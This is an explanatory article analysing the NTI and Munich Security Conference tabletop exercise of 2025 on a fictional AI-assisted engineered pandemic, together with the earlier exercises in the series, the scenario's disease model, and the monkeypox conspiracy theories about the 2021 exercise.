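# The Munich Security Conference exercise on an AI-enabled biological attack

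## The study in brief and the terms needed to follow it

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, and the Munich Security Conference (MSC), a yearly meeting of political and military leaders in Germany, presented a fictional pandemic to 14 senior experts and former officials. In the scenario, extremists use AI tools to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. NTI published the results that December. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) sets out six findings from the discussion and adds four recommendations of its own. Euronews (2025) covered the report the same month, and the scenario drew wider attention when The Telegraph wrote about it in November 2026.

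The organisers of the Munich exercise wrote a story in which an AI-enabled biological attack had already succeeded, then asked participants what they made of it and what governments and companies should do. "Study" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the exercise. It was not an experiment, because nobody tested an AI system or compared people who had AI tools with people who did not. It was also not a forecast, because nobody calculated how likely such an attack was within a given period. The scenario's dates, which begin in July 2026, are only part of the story, so the fact that July 2026 passed without such an outbreak doesn't count for or against the organisers.

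The exercise produced the considered opinions of well-informed people about a scenario the organisers had invented. Those opinions are useful, particularly on which institutions would fail first. They cannot establish that AI makes the attack possible, because the organisers wrote that into the scenario. NTI's short public summary, *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, calls the scenario a "plausible near-term risk", which is a weaker claim than calling it likely.

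### Who ran the exercise and who paid for it

NTI works on nuclear and biological threats and on dangers from new technology. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and the former US senator Sam Nunn set it up in 2001, and its biology programme is called NTI | bio. Ernest Moniz, then NTI's chief executive, co-chaired the exercise. He is a physicist and was US energy secretary from 2013 to 2017, according to The National's *Former US energy secretary Moniz warns on dangers of AI* (2025), which covers his remarks about AI and nuclear weapons at the same conference. By the 2026 conference, Christine Wormuth was NTI's president and chief executive.

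The MSC dates from 1963. It has no power to decide anything, and its value lies in who attends. Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador who presides over the council of the conference's foundation, co-chaired the exercise for the MSC. The MSC and NTI had already run four biological exercises together, and they hold them in Munich partly to get biology onto the agenda of people who spend most of their time on armies and alliances. In their acknowledgements, Severance and colleagues thank the MSC for helping to make biosecurity a pillar of international security. NTI describes advocacy as part of its job. The exercise was therefore meant to persuade as well as to investigate, and the organisers were open about that.

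Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded the exercise and the report, and the report says neither would have been possible without its support. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, shortly before the report came out using the old name. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, much of it in close partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also recommended a three-year grant of $7,831,500 for NTI's work on catastrophic biological risks, including the safety of gene synthesis and the international rules against biological weapons. Jaime Yassif, one of the report's four authors and the head of NTI's biology programme, previously ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work and recommended about $40 million in grants in that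 role.

The organisation that wrote the scenario, chose the guests and summed up what they said had worked for years on the premise that such risks deserve more attention, and its funder shares that premise. This does not make the findings wrong, but a sceptic would want the same conclusions from people with less invested in them. The later evidence on AI and biology is useful partly for that reason.

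### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which invited participants respond to an invented crisis that unfolds in stages. Armed forces, hospitals and emergency planners use the format because it is cheap and safe. The organisers write a scenario and divide it into stages, called moves. Each move opens with new events, which the participants discuss. A facilitator keeps the discussion on schedule and focused on the questions the organisers want answered. Afterwards, somebody turns the notes into a report.

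The Munich exercise had three moves and covered thirteen months of fictional time. A production company made mock news films to tell the story, and Deloitte consultants built the disease model that supplied the case numbers. Kevin O'Prey, who has facilitated the series, also co-wrote the report. In the first move, participants discussed what the AI tools in the story were and why so little prevented their misuse. In the second, they discussed the risks and benefits specific to such tools. In the third, they played members of an international commission of inquiry and reviewed a list of possible safeguards. They considered how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much it would hinder useful science, then said whether to adopt it, reject it or study it further.

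Organisers tend to describe the purpose of these events modestly. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, ran a separate pandemic simulation with the MSC in February 2024 and presents its simulations as a way to foster dialogue and look for solutions. NTI's stated aim for the 2022 exercise in its own series was to find gaps in the world's ability to prevent and respond to severe biological events. The format suits that aim because a virologist, a counterterrorism official and an executive at a company that sells DNA seldom have to work through the same problem in the same order, and doing so makes it fairly obvious where each had assumed that one of the others was in charge.

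Such an exercise is less useful for other purposes. The organisers fix the course of events in advance, so the size of the disaster reflects their assumptions, not the participants' decisions. Different participants might also have given different advice. Finally, people tend to find a detailed story more probable than a bare one, although each added detail makes it less probable.

Severance and colleagues mostly report the participants' views without names, using phrases such as "several participants", so a reader can seldom tell whether a point came from the person in the room who knew most about it. They summarize the conversation in six findings and add four recommendations that are theirs alone, stating that the participants do not necessarily agree with them.

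### Chatbots and biological design tools

NTI uses the label AIxBio for AI capabilities applied to the life sciences. The label covers large language models, biological design tools, and AI that automates laboratory work.

A large language model is the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. It learns from enormous amounts of text, and users communicate with it in ordinary language. In biology, it can help roughly as a well-read colleague would, by explaining a paper, suggesting where to look next, or helping to work out why something went wrong.

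A biological design tool learns from biological data instead, and it predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. The best-known relative of these tools is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold learned from the many experimentally determined structures in a public archive. It predicts a new protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, usually within minutes or hours. Researchers use such predictions to understand diseases and to find places where a drug might act. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker for the reverse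 problem, designing proteins that do not exist in nature. The word "design" in the name of these tools comes from that problem.

Anyone who can put a question into words can use a chatbot, but someone without training would not know what to ask a biological design tool for or what to do with the protein structure it predicted. Severance and colleagues expected developers to combine the two kinds of system "in the near future", so that a user could state a goal in plain language and have the chatbot run the specialised software. They thought this could open design tools to many more non-experts. They also expected later design tools to handle systems much more complex than single proteins.

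### Misuse, skill and the existing controls

All of these tools are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. In their foreword to the report, Moniz and Ischinger compare them with knowledge of the atomic nucleus, which led to both power stations and bombs. They add that governments essentially owned the nuclear programmes, whereas private companies and individuals all over the world can build and use the new tools.

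Uplift means how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources alone. The concern here is how much uplift a tool would give someone with bad intentions. If a chatbot gives a correct answer that a search engine would have given just as quickly, the uplift is zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, such as a surgeon's ability to stitch. It is the main reason to expect uplift to be smaller in a laboratory than on a written test. Several Munich participants thought that the need for tacit knowledge, and the difficulty of getting materials and equipment, would continue to hinder a would-be attacker however good the AI's advice became.

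One of the older safeguards, DNA synthesis screening, also applies at the step where a digital design becomes a physical substance. Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and in screening these companies check who is ordering and what they are ordering. Many of the larger firms follow voluntary common standards through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

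Two newer ideas apply to the AI tools themselves. Managed access means giving a tool only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. The checks get stricter as the tool gets riskier, from simple registration to a close look at the user's institution, credentials and project. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. It relies on the developer's tests to detect when a model has crossed it.

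The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has no verification system. The treaty on chemical weapons has a standing organisation with inspectors, but negotiations to give the BWC something comparable collapsed in 2001. Member states still largely rely on one another's assurances that they are complying. Moniz and Ischinger judge that the BWC lacks the means and agility to deal with AI, and NTI held a round table on modernising it at the 2026 conference.

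### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

The second of the report's six findings contains two claims that much of the public argument about AI and biological weapons treats as one. One is that AI lowers barriers, so that less skilled people can do what only experts can do now. The other is that AI raises the ceiling, so that experts can do worse things than they could before. Moniz and Ischinger expect "barriers to entry" to fall and the potential for harm to grow at the same time.

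Either claim could be true without the other. A chatbot that helped users understand the published literature but offered nothing beyond it would lower barriers without raising the ceiling. A design tool that only a few hundred specialists could operate might raise the ceiling without lowering barriers for anyone else. Lower barriers increase the number of people who could cause a disaster, while a higher ceiling increases the size of the disaster that a small number could cause. If both happen together, the risks multiply, and the Munich participants thought that the combination of language models, design tools and automated laboratories was driving both trends.

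The two claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test the first fairly directly by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks, letting half of them use AI and comparing the results. The second is much harder to test, because there is no ordinary level of performance to compare against when something new may have become possible, and no responsible scientist would make something dangerous to find out. Evidence on the ceiling therefore tends to be indirect and comes from what design tools achieve in medicine and other benign work.

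The choice of safeguards also depends on whether the concern is beginners or experts. Someone worried mainly about beginners will look first at what public chatbots will answer, but if the worry is about experts, the specialised tools and the terms on which developers provide them matter more.

The Munich scenario fits the second claim better than the first. Its fictional extremists are well funded and include trained microbiologists and virologists, so in the story AI extends what already capable people can do. The participants broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could attempt this kind of attack in early 2025, though they thought less skilled groups might soon be able to. They also discussed the threat of lone amateurs using a chatbot, but the plot does not illustrate it.

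## The earlier pandemic exercises at Munich, 2019 to 2022

Before the 2025 exercise, NTI led four other groups through fictional pandemics at or around the Munich conference, one a year from 2019 to 2022. All four scenarios involved an engineered pathogen, and AI tools first appeared in 2025. The organisers published worldwide death tolls for three of the four, and the 2025 scenario's toll of 60 million is close to the lowest of those three.

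| Exercise | Fictional cause | Pathogen | Final cases | Final deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Terrorist release, possibly with a state sponsor | Plague | No total given | No total given |
| February 2020 | Accident at a state's secret weapons laboratory | Influenza | Over 2 billion | Over 50 million |
| March 2021 | Terrorist release, with help from laboratory scientists | Monkeypox | 3.2 billion | 271 million |
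| February 2022 | State attack on a rival's cattle | Akhmeta virus | 2.2 billion | Over 120 million |

### Plague in 2019, influenza in 2020

NTI held the first exercise on 14 February 2019, the eve of that year's conference, with Georgetown University's Center for Global Health Science and Security and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The Canadian government and Open Philanthropy funded it. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019) lists only NTI and these two partners as conveners, although NTI now counts the event as the first of its joint exercises with the MSC.

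In the exercise, eighteen current and former leaders responded to an outbreak of pneumonic plague in Vestia, an invented country with an insurgency. About 80 per cent of patients died. Scientists then found that the strain was engineered, a terrorist group claimed responsibility, and intelligence reports linked the group to a possible state sponsor. The organisers drew partly on two real crises in which the United Nations had to improvise: the use of chemical weapons in Syria in 2013 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

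The participants agreed that the World Health Organization (WHO) could lead the medical response to such an attack but not the whole effort. They disagreed strongly about whether the UN should appoint a permanent coordinator in advance. Supporters thought this would save time and might deter attackers, while opponents preferred to pick a leader once the nature of the crisis was clear. Most participants from public health wanted treating the sick to take priority over finding the culprits. Those from security replied that finding the culprits was how to prevent another attack.

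The organisers favoured the permanent coordinator. They also asked for a UN expert panel by December 2019, a meeting in 2020 on sharing genetic data, a stronger UN team to investigate alleged attacks, and more money for national preparedness.

The second exercise took place at the conference in mid-February 2020, shortly after the WHO had declared COVID-19 an international emergency. NTI had written the scenario the previous autumn. *Preventing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Cameron, Yassif and colleagues, 2020) describes how an engineered influenza virus spreads from Aplea, a fictional middle-income country with a growing biotechnology industry. Aplea's government insists that the suspect laboratory does defensive work. Former employees and other intelligence sources eventually prove that the laboratory makes weapons and that the virus escaped by accident.

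The toll of more than 50 million deaths depends on an assumption by NTI's modellers that governments would mainly isolate patients until a vaccine arrived. That assumption soon looked odd, because within weeks of the exercise real governments were closing schools and ordering people to stay at home.

Because the culprit was a government, much of the discussion was about trust between states. The BWC asks its members for yearly reports on their biological research, and 54 per cent of the 183 members had sent none in the previous three years. Several industry participants were surprised by how little oversight there was of DNA synthesis. No government at the time required DNA makers to screen their orders.

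NTI's main proposals were a new international body to reduce the risks of biotechnology and a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a UN team that would investigate outbreaks of unclear origin. The WHO investigates natural outbreaks and the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged attacks, but nobody has clear responsibility for an outbreak that might be either. NTI also wanted research funders to require safety reviews, governments to open their laboratories to more visits and exchanges, and the UN to appoint the coordinator NTI had asked for in 2019.

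### Monkeypox in 2021, a cattle virus in 2022

The MSC was a full partner by the third exercise, which NTI dates to 17 March 2021. Moniz and Ischinger chaired it online, and 19 leaders and experts took part, including the WHO's head of emergencies and George Gao, who ran China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention.

Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021) describe the scenario in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*. On 15 May 2022, a terrorist group from Arnica, helped by sympathisers at the country's leading virology institute, attacks neighbouring Brinia with an engineered strain of monkeypox. The group intends a regional disaster, but the disease spreads worldwide. By the end of the scenario on 1 December 2023, 3.2 billion people have caught it and 271 million have died, the largest toll in the series.

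The scenario used two more invented countries to illustrate the lesson about preparedness. Dranma brings in masks, testing and limits on gatherings early, while Cardus keeps its economy open, plays down the virus and has far more deaths. One participant remarked that this matched the experience of COVID-19. The similarity was to be expected, since the organisers wrote the scenario a year into that pandemic with its lessons in mind.

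NTI therefore recommended national plans with "triggers", conditions agreed in advance that start a response before anyone is certain how bad an outbreak will be. It wanted the WHO to adopt a graded alert system, because the existing declaration of an international emergency was all or nothing and so encouraged officials to wait. It also proposed a preparedness fund of at least $10 billion a year for ten years and a UN panel on medical supplies, and again recommended the Joint Assessment Mechanism and the new biosecurity body.

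In the fourth exercise, held online on 17 February 2022, a state called Manria attacks the cattle of its rival, Andoriban, with an engineered strain of Akhmeta virus. Manria intends only economic damage, but the virus spreads to people and kills more than 120 million over 20 months. Manria's hackers disrupt the response and help hide the outbreak's origin. NTI's announcement mentions 19 participants, while its later summary mentions 22.

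NTI's *New Digital Report Warns that World is Not Prepared* lists the recommendations, which came out the following year: the Joint Assessment Mechanism, a UN unit to coordinate responses, better computer security in laboratories and health systems, and more intelligence work on biological threats.

### What changed before AI entered the story

NTI and the MSC held no joint exercise in 2023 or 2024. The exercises resumed in 2025 and took up AI, as earlier ones had taken up other new technologies. In 2019, Cameron and colleagues had worried about desktop machines that print DNA, and the 2022 scenario added cyberattacks. At a launch event in February 2024, NTI was already saying that AI made existing biological risks worse.

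The culprits alternated between terrorists and states, with no such progression, probably because the organisers wanted to examine a different weakness each time. But their emphasis did change. In 2019 they mainly wanted to know who would be in charge after an attack. By 2025 they were giving much more attention to the tools an attacker might use beforehand, and to what the tools' developers could do about it.

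The size of the 2025 catastrophe is not evidence of how much AI would help an attacker, because the organisers evidently considered a disaster on that scale plausible without it. In all four earlier scenarios, fictional scientists engineer a dangerous pathogen without any help from AI, and the 2021 pathogen kills more than four times as many people as the one in 2025.

### One new institution and several unanswered requests

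The clearest result of the series is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation based in Geneva. NTI launched it on 15 February 2024, alongside that year's Munich conference (NTI, 2024). Its first product was the Common Mechanism, software that DNA makers can use for screening. Participants in the 2021 exercise had pointed out that screening was slow and expensive, so companies that skipped it had a commercial advantage. Cheaper software reduces that advantage, although IBBIS cannot make anyone use it.

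IBBIS has a narrower scope than the body NTI proposed in 2021. That plan covered research from funding to publication, while NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* describes an initial focus on DNA synthesis and a remit that will grow over time. Private donors paid the first operating costs.

It is harder to say how much credit the exercises deserve. NTI and the World Economic Forum had already called for a common screening system, and suggested a new international body, at Davos in January 2020, a month before the second exercise. The idea did not come out of the discussion at Munich, but the exercises probably helped win support for it. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief who took part in 2019 and 2021, later joined the advisory group of IBBIS.

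After the 2020, 2021 and 2022 exercises, NTI recommended that the UN set up the Joint Assessment Mechanism, but the UN did not do so. The mechanism is not among the four headline recommendations that Severance and colleagues made in 2025. NTI first asked for a permanent UN coordinator in 2019 and was still asking for one in 2023, under the name of a Response Coordination Unit.

These outcomes differed mostly because of who had to agree. NTI could found an organisation in Geneva with donors' money and willing partners, but the Joint Assessment Mechanism needed a vote in the UN General Assembly and then the cooperation of whichever government had the outbreak on its territory. In 2019, participants already expected quarrels among the permanent members of the Security Council to hamper any investigation, and in 2021 they noted that the Secretary-General's existing mechanism had never investigated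 a biological incident.

Two of the 2021 proposals have real counterparts, though NTI was one of many organisations calling for such changes after COVID-19. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022, with far less than $10 billion a year. In 2024 the WHO's member states created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", which the WHO declares in the 2025 scenario.

### How people mistook the 2021 scenario for a plan

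In May 2022 doctors began to find monkeypox, which the WHO later renamed mpox, in countries where it did not normally occur. NTI's report, published the previous November, included a fictional timeline in which terrorists release monkeypox on 15 May 2022, and social media users soon found it.

A Facebook post of 21 May said that NTI had "accurately predicted" the outbreak, according to HKBU Fact Check's *The Nuclear Threat Initiative report did not predict monkeypox outbreak* (2022). On the Chinese network Weibo, the nationalist influencer Shu Chang told 6.41 million followers that the report showed an American plan to leak an engineered virus. More than 7,500 users liked the post, according to Fortune's *How a Chinese nationalist influencer is stoking conspiracy theories* (2022), and similar posts collected tens of thousands of likes. Any such plan would have been shared with George Gao,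 the head of China's disease-control agency, who was on the published list of participants.

The story spread well beyond China. The New York Post called the exercise "eerily" similar to the real outbreak, and Muller-Heyndyk (2022), in *False*, found people sharing the article alongside claims that the virus was engineered or planned. Foreign Policy (2022) reported that by August the Kremlin was using the coincidence in a disinformation campaign.

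NTI answered on 24 May with a statement and a list of questions and answers. It called the timing "purely a coincidence" and said it had chosen monkeypox from several pathogens offered by its expert advisers, partly because monkeypox differed from the COVID-19 virus. Nigeria had had a monkeypox outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States had both recorded cases in 2021. NTI added that it had seen no compelling evidence of engineering in the virus in the real outbreak, and that the circulating strain had historically killed at most about 1 per cent of patients.

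The later course of the outbreak supports NTI's account. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn't mean outbreak was planned* (2022) cites WHO figures from 10 August of 27,814 confirmed cases and 11 deaths, about one death per 2,500 cases. In the scenario, roughly one patient in twelve dies. Schirrmacher's *Fact check* (2022), written for the German broadcaster DW, adds that the real virus was less infectious than the fictional one and spread in different ways. The main points in common are the disease, which experts had good reasons to choose, and the month, which was a coincidence.

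NTI had itself pointed out an earlier resemblance. In his foreword to the 2020 report, Moniz wrote that the fictional influenza had swept the globe "in a way eerily similar to COVID-19". He meant, reasonably, that the exercise had addressed the right weaknesses, but suspicious readers could take the remark differently. Setting a scenario on exact dates in the near future makes such coincidences more noticeable. NTI did so again in 2025, when it set the first move of the new scenario 17 months ahead.

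## The scenario of February 2025 and how its model reaches 60 million deaths

The first move opens on 15 July 2026 in Ankovia, a fictional country where doctors in several cities have started seeing the same unusual infection at the same time. This pattern immediately makes the authorities suspicious, and scientists soon find signs of genetic engineering in the virus, known in the scenario as the neo-enterovirus. Most people who catch it have mild symptoms or none, but about one in ten becomes paralysed and will die without a ventilator. Twelve other countries also have cases, and the worldwide total is 54,712 cases and 821 deaths. No vaccine or drug works, and some countries are already short of ventilators.

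By the second move, on 12 August 2026, there are 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths. The WHO declares a "pandemic emergency", an alert level it had no power to use when the exercise took place. The new rules allowing it came into force on 19 September 2025, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). In the scenario, researchers are using AI to speed up work on a vaccine, while hospitals in poorer countries are running badly short of ventilators.

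The authorities have also found the culprits, an Ankovian extremist group called KILL-9. The group is wealthy and includes trained virologists. Its members hate the state of their country and want an apocalypse, which they expect to survive on a self-sufficient rural compound. They posed as a synthetic biology start-up to buy laboratory supplies, including custom-made DNA. Evidence from the compound confirms that they used AI tools for predicting protein structures, for DNA assembly and for predicting interactions between pathogens and their hosts. All three kinds of tool have ordinary uses in medical research. Severance and colleagues don't specify how much of the work the tools did or how much the virologists could have done without them.

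Four weeks is quick for an investigation of this kind, but the organisers needed a culprit early so that participants could spend the second move discussing AI tools.

The third move takes place a year later, on 14 August 2027. By then there have been 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. Vaccine distribution is just beginning, and people are still dying in large numbers. Governments have set up an International Commission of Inquiry into the first pandemic caused by an AI-engineered pathogen.

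More than 99.9 per cent of the deaths therefore happen between the second move and the third, in a year that the scenario skips. Participants did not have to decide whether to close schools or how to ration ventilators. The organisers wanted advice on preventing the misuse of AI, so the pandemic mainly had to be very severe, and the disease model determined how severe it was.

### How the model works

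Ryan Ritterson and Audrey Cerles of Deloitte built a compartmental model, a standard tool for studying epidemics. Such a model divides the population into groups and uses equations to calculate how many people move between groups over time, without tracking individuals.

Everyone starts out susceptible except the people already infected. Someone who catches the virus moves into the "exposed" group, where they cannot yet pass it on, and a few days later into the infectious group. Nine in ten infectious people recover, and the rest become paralysed and then either get a ventilator or die. Most patients on ventilators eventually recover, and the others die. A separate group for vaccinated people stays empty until the vaccine arrives.

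The rate of new infections depends mainly on how many people are infectious and how many are still susceptible. Newly infected people soon infect others, so the epidemic grows exponentially at first. It slows when people reduce their contacts or when fewer susceptible people remain. The modellers ran this calculation separately for each of the WHO's six regions because the regions differ greatly in population and hospital equipment.

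AI is part of the scenario's plot, but nothing in the model's equations represents it. The calculation starts when infected people are already present in countries around the world, so it would give the same result if KILL-9 had not used AI.

### Measured inputs and chosen ones

The report's appendix gives a value for each input and usually a source. The word "Scenario" in place of a source means that the exercise's designers chose the value.

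| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People infected by each patient at the start | 2.4 | Two real outbreaks in 2022 |
| Effect of distancing and masks | 40% less transmission from day 30 | Studies of COVID-19 |
| Ventilators worldwide | 658,226 | Estimates of intensive-care beds |
| Time on a ventilator | 28 days | A small group of children |
| Survival on a ventilator | 95% | Studies of pneumonia in ventilated patients |
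| Infections that become severe | 10% | Chosen for the scenario |
| Severe patients who seek treatment | 90% | Chosen for the scenario |
| Start of vaccination | Day 400 | Chosen for the scenario |
| Vaccination rate | 4 million doses a day | Chosen for the scenario |

The transmission figure comes from a study of the natural virus on which the fictional one is based, *Inferring enterovirus D68 transmission dynamics from the genomic data* (Grunnill, Eshaghi and colleagues, 2024). They estimated that at the peak of the outbreaks each patient infected 2.7 other people in Ontario and 2.1 in Maryland. The model uses the midpoint, 2.4, which is sensible but inexact because both estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges of about 1.8 to 4.1 for Ontario and 1.4 to 3.2 for Maryland.

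For distancing, the modellers relied on a review of evidence on masks and a study of COVID-19 restrictions in 131 countries. According to a summary of the 131-country study by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), a University of Washington group, restrictions took one to three weeks to change the rate of spread. Bans on public events and on gatherings of more than ten people appeared to reduce the rate by day 28. A benefit from distancing that arrives on day 30 is consistent with these findings.

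The model overestimates how many pandemic patients hospitals could ventilate. The modellers started from the number of intensive-care beds per head, which is usually higher than the number of ventilators, and assumed that hospitals would quickly find enough ventilators to match. They set none aside for patients with other illnesses. The model also omits doctors and nurses, though ventilators need trained staff to run them.

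The 10 per cent rate of severe illness affects the death toll more than any other choice in the model. Severance and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 200 to 400 times the rate at which untreated polio causes respiratory failure. The 10 per cent figure has no source because the disease does not exist. The designers also assumed that nobody was immune at the start and that people of all ages were equally likely to catch the virus.

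### From infections to deaths

The final death toll is 7.0 per cent of the final number of cases. Arithmetic on the published values shows that this percentage, which is not itself an input, results from the 10 per cent rate of severe illness and a shortage of ventilators.

Of every 1,000 people infected, 100 become severely ill. Ten of those die without reaching treatment, and the other 90 go to hospital. If all 90 have ventilators, 5 per cent still die, or 4.5 people on average, which brings the total to 14.5 deaths per 1,000 infections, or 1.45 per cent. If there are no ventilators, all 100 die, and the rate is 10 per cent. For the scenario's 857 million infections, the first rate would eventually mean about 12 million deaths and the second about 86 million.

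The actual figure rises from 1.5 per cent at the first move to 2.7 per cent at the second and 7.0 per cent at the third. Part of the rise is due to the delay between infection and death, which means few people have died early in an epidemic. Most of the rest is due to hospitals filling up.

Even 7.0 per cent underestimates how deadly the outbreak would finally be. The model counts everyone who has ever been infected as a case, including people who caught the virus the day before and don't yet feel ill. Many of those infected had neither recovered nor died when the count stopped. About 86 million of the 857 million would eventually become severely ill. Sixty million had died, and ventilators could have saved at most 9 million in the time available. That leaves at least 16 million people who were severely ill or soon would be, almost all with no prospect of a ventilator. The infections already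 counted would therefore have killed about 75 million people in total, even if nobody else had caught the virus after 14 August 2027.

The broad meaning of "case" also makes the scenario hard to compare with real outbreaks. Health authorities normally report cases that a doctor or laboratory has confirmed, and they miss many mild ones. The fictional news reports give the model's total as if health authorities had detected every infection, which no country could do. An official count in the same pandemic would be much lower, so the share of known patients who died would be much higher than 7 per cent.

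In another respect the toll is too low, because the model includes only deaths from the virus itself. It excludes, for example, people who die of heart attacks because intensive-care units are full.

### Why more ventilators would not have been enough

Each patient occupies a ventilator for 28 days, so once all of the world's 658,226 ventilators are in use, they can take about 23,500 new patients a day. That capacity differs greatly between regions.

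| WHO region | Population (millions) | Ventilators | Ventilators per 100,000 people | New patients a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,163 | 36,042 | 3.1 | 1,287 |
| Americas | 1,030 | 220,830 | 21.5 | 7,887 |
| South-East Asia | 2,056 | 50,041 | 2.4 | 1,787 |
| Europe | 931 | 122,108 | 13.1 | 4,361 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 767 | 83,361 | 10.9 | 2,977 |
| Western Pacific | 1,933 | 145,844 | 7.5 | 5,209 |

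The last column is the number of ventilators divided by 28. South-East Asia has a quarter of the people in the model but less than 8 per cent of the ventilators. The Americas have half as many people as South-East Asia but more than four times as many ventilators.

Since 9 per cent of infected people become severely ill and seek treatment, 23,500 ventilator places a day are enough for about 260,000 new infections a day. The scenario averages 2.3 million new infections a day in the year between the second and third moves, so demand for ventilators is roughly nine times what the world can supply, even if hospitals could send spare machines to wherever patients needed them.

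This limits how many lives extra ventilators could save. If every ventilator had been in constant use for all 400 days, hospitals could have treated 9.4 million people and saved 8.9 million of them. Doubling the world's stock before the outbreak would have saved at most another 8.9 million, and most of the people who died would still have died. In an outbreak this large, only preventing infections could have made the death toll several times smaller.

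In the early weeks, the story describes a worse crisis than the model produces. At the second move, Severance and colleagues describe healthcare systems around the world as reaching their breaking points. But 363,333 infections lead to only about 36,000 severe cases, and the model has 18 ventilators for each of those cases. Africa's ventilators alone would nearly be enough. Local shortages are still plausible, because patients cluster in particular cities and real hospitals use many of their ventilators for other illnesses. But the model doesn't produce a worldwide breakdown until later.

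### What the model assumes about distancing

If day 400 of the model, when vaccination begins, is the date of the third move, then the model starts on 10 July 2026 and distancing takes effect on 9 August, three days before the second move. From then on, each infected person infects 1.44 others instead of 2.4.

The change appears in the published case counts, where infections double about every ten days between the first two moves and about every 33 days on average over the following year. The measures have a larger effect than the 40 per cent cut in cases described in the appendix, because the reduction applies again at each round of infection. While most people are still susceptible, the tenth round is less than 1 per cent of the size it would have been without distancing.

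A reproduction number of 1.44 is still above one, so the epidemic keeps growing. To stop the growth, people would have had to cut transmission by about 58 per cent instead of 40. The model keeps the reduction at 40 per cent in every region for more than a year, while deaths rise from thousands to tens of millions.

People would probably not behave so steadily. Governments facing a disease that paralysed one in ten of those infected would probably go further than they did for COVID-19, and many people would stay at home without an order. But people also tire of restrictions, and some families cannot afford to stop working for a year. The modellers could not know which effect would be stronger, and a constant was the simplest choice. The final toll depends heavily on that choice, much as the toll in NTI's 2020 exercise depended on the assumption that governments would do little beyond isolating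 patients. Only 11 per cent of the model's population has caught the virus by the end, so the same assumptions could produce a much higher toll if the calculation ran for longer.

### The vaccine on day 400

When an epidemic doubles every month or so, the date of the vaccine matters a great deal. A vaccine on day 400 has a reasonable precedent. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2022) found that the COVID-19 vaccines it examined received emergency authorisation 326 to 706 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. CEPI funds vaccine development, and its chair, Jane Halton, took part in the Munich exercise.

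The scenario's vaccine would therefore have been among the quicker ones in that pandemic, though not the quickest. This is a little odd, since AI is supposed to have accelerated the work. Elsewhere in their report, Severance and colleagues suggest that AI could cut the development of vaccines and treatments from months to weeks or even days. In the scenario, the attackers get a new virus with AI's help, but the defenders are still slower than the fastest vaccine makers of 2020. The designers may have allowed for human trials and manufacturing, which better software does little to shorten, and they may also have simply needed a long pandemic. The appendix doesn't explain the choice.

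The published counts allow a rough estimate of what an earlier vaccine would have changed. If infections grew at a steady rate between the second and third moves, about 180 million people had caught the virus by day 326, a fifth of the final total. Growth had probably slowed somewhat by then, which would make the true figure higher.

CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets a far more ambitious target of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The same steady growth would mean about 1.5 million infections by day 100 of the scenario. Even if faster early growth had doubled that number, more than 99 per cent of the infections would still have been to come.

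In the real COVID-19 pandemic, a vaccine within 100 days might have saved 8 million lives, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*. One of the researchers, Gregory Barnsley, stressed that better infrastructure and fairer distribution would also save lives. That applies to the scenario too, because a vaccine authorised on day 100 protects nobody until factories make it and clinics administer it.

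### An error in the vaccination rate

The report seems clearly mistaken about the speed of vaccination. Its model assumes 4 million doses a day worldwide, which Severance and colleagues describe as close to the peak during COVID-19. The real peak was about ten times higher. Fry and Rapp (2021), in *46% of the world's population has received a COVID vaccine*, put it at 43.8 million doses a day in June 2021, using figures from Our World in Data, the database that Severance and colleagues cite for their own number. A separate Bloomberg count, in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, gives about 43 million a day, almost half of them in China.

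Individual countries came close to or far exceeded the scenario's worldwide vaccination rate. The United States averaged 3.3 million doses a day in the second week of April 2021, according to the White House's *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021). In mainland China, health workers gave 24.7 million doses on 24 June 2021, according to *COVID-19 vaccination program in the mainland of China*. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, but the report offers no way to check.

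The error does not affect the figure of 60 million deaths, because vaccination starts on the day the count ends. It would greatly affect any projection beyond that day. The model's population is 7.88 billion and each person needs one dose, so vaccinating everyone would take about 5.4 years at 4 million doses a day, compared with about six months at the real peak rate.

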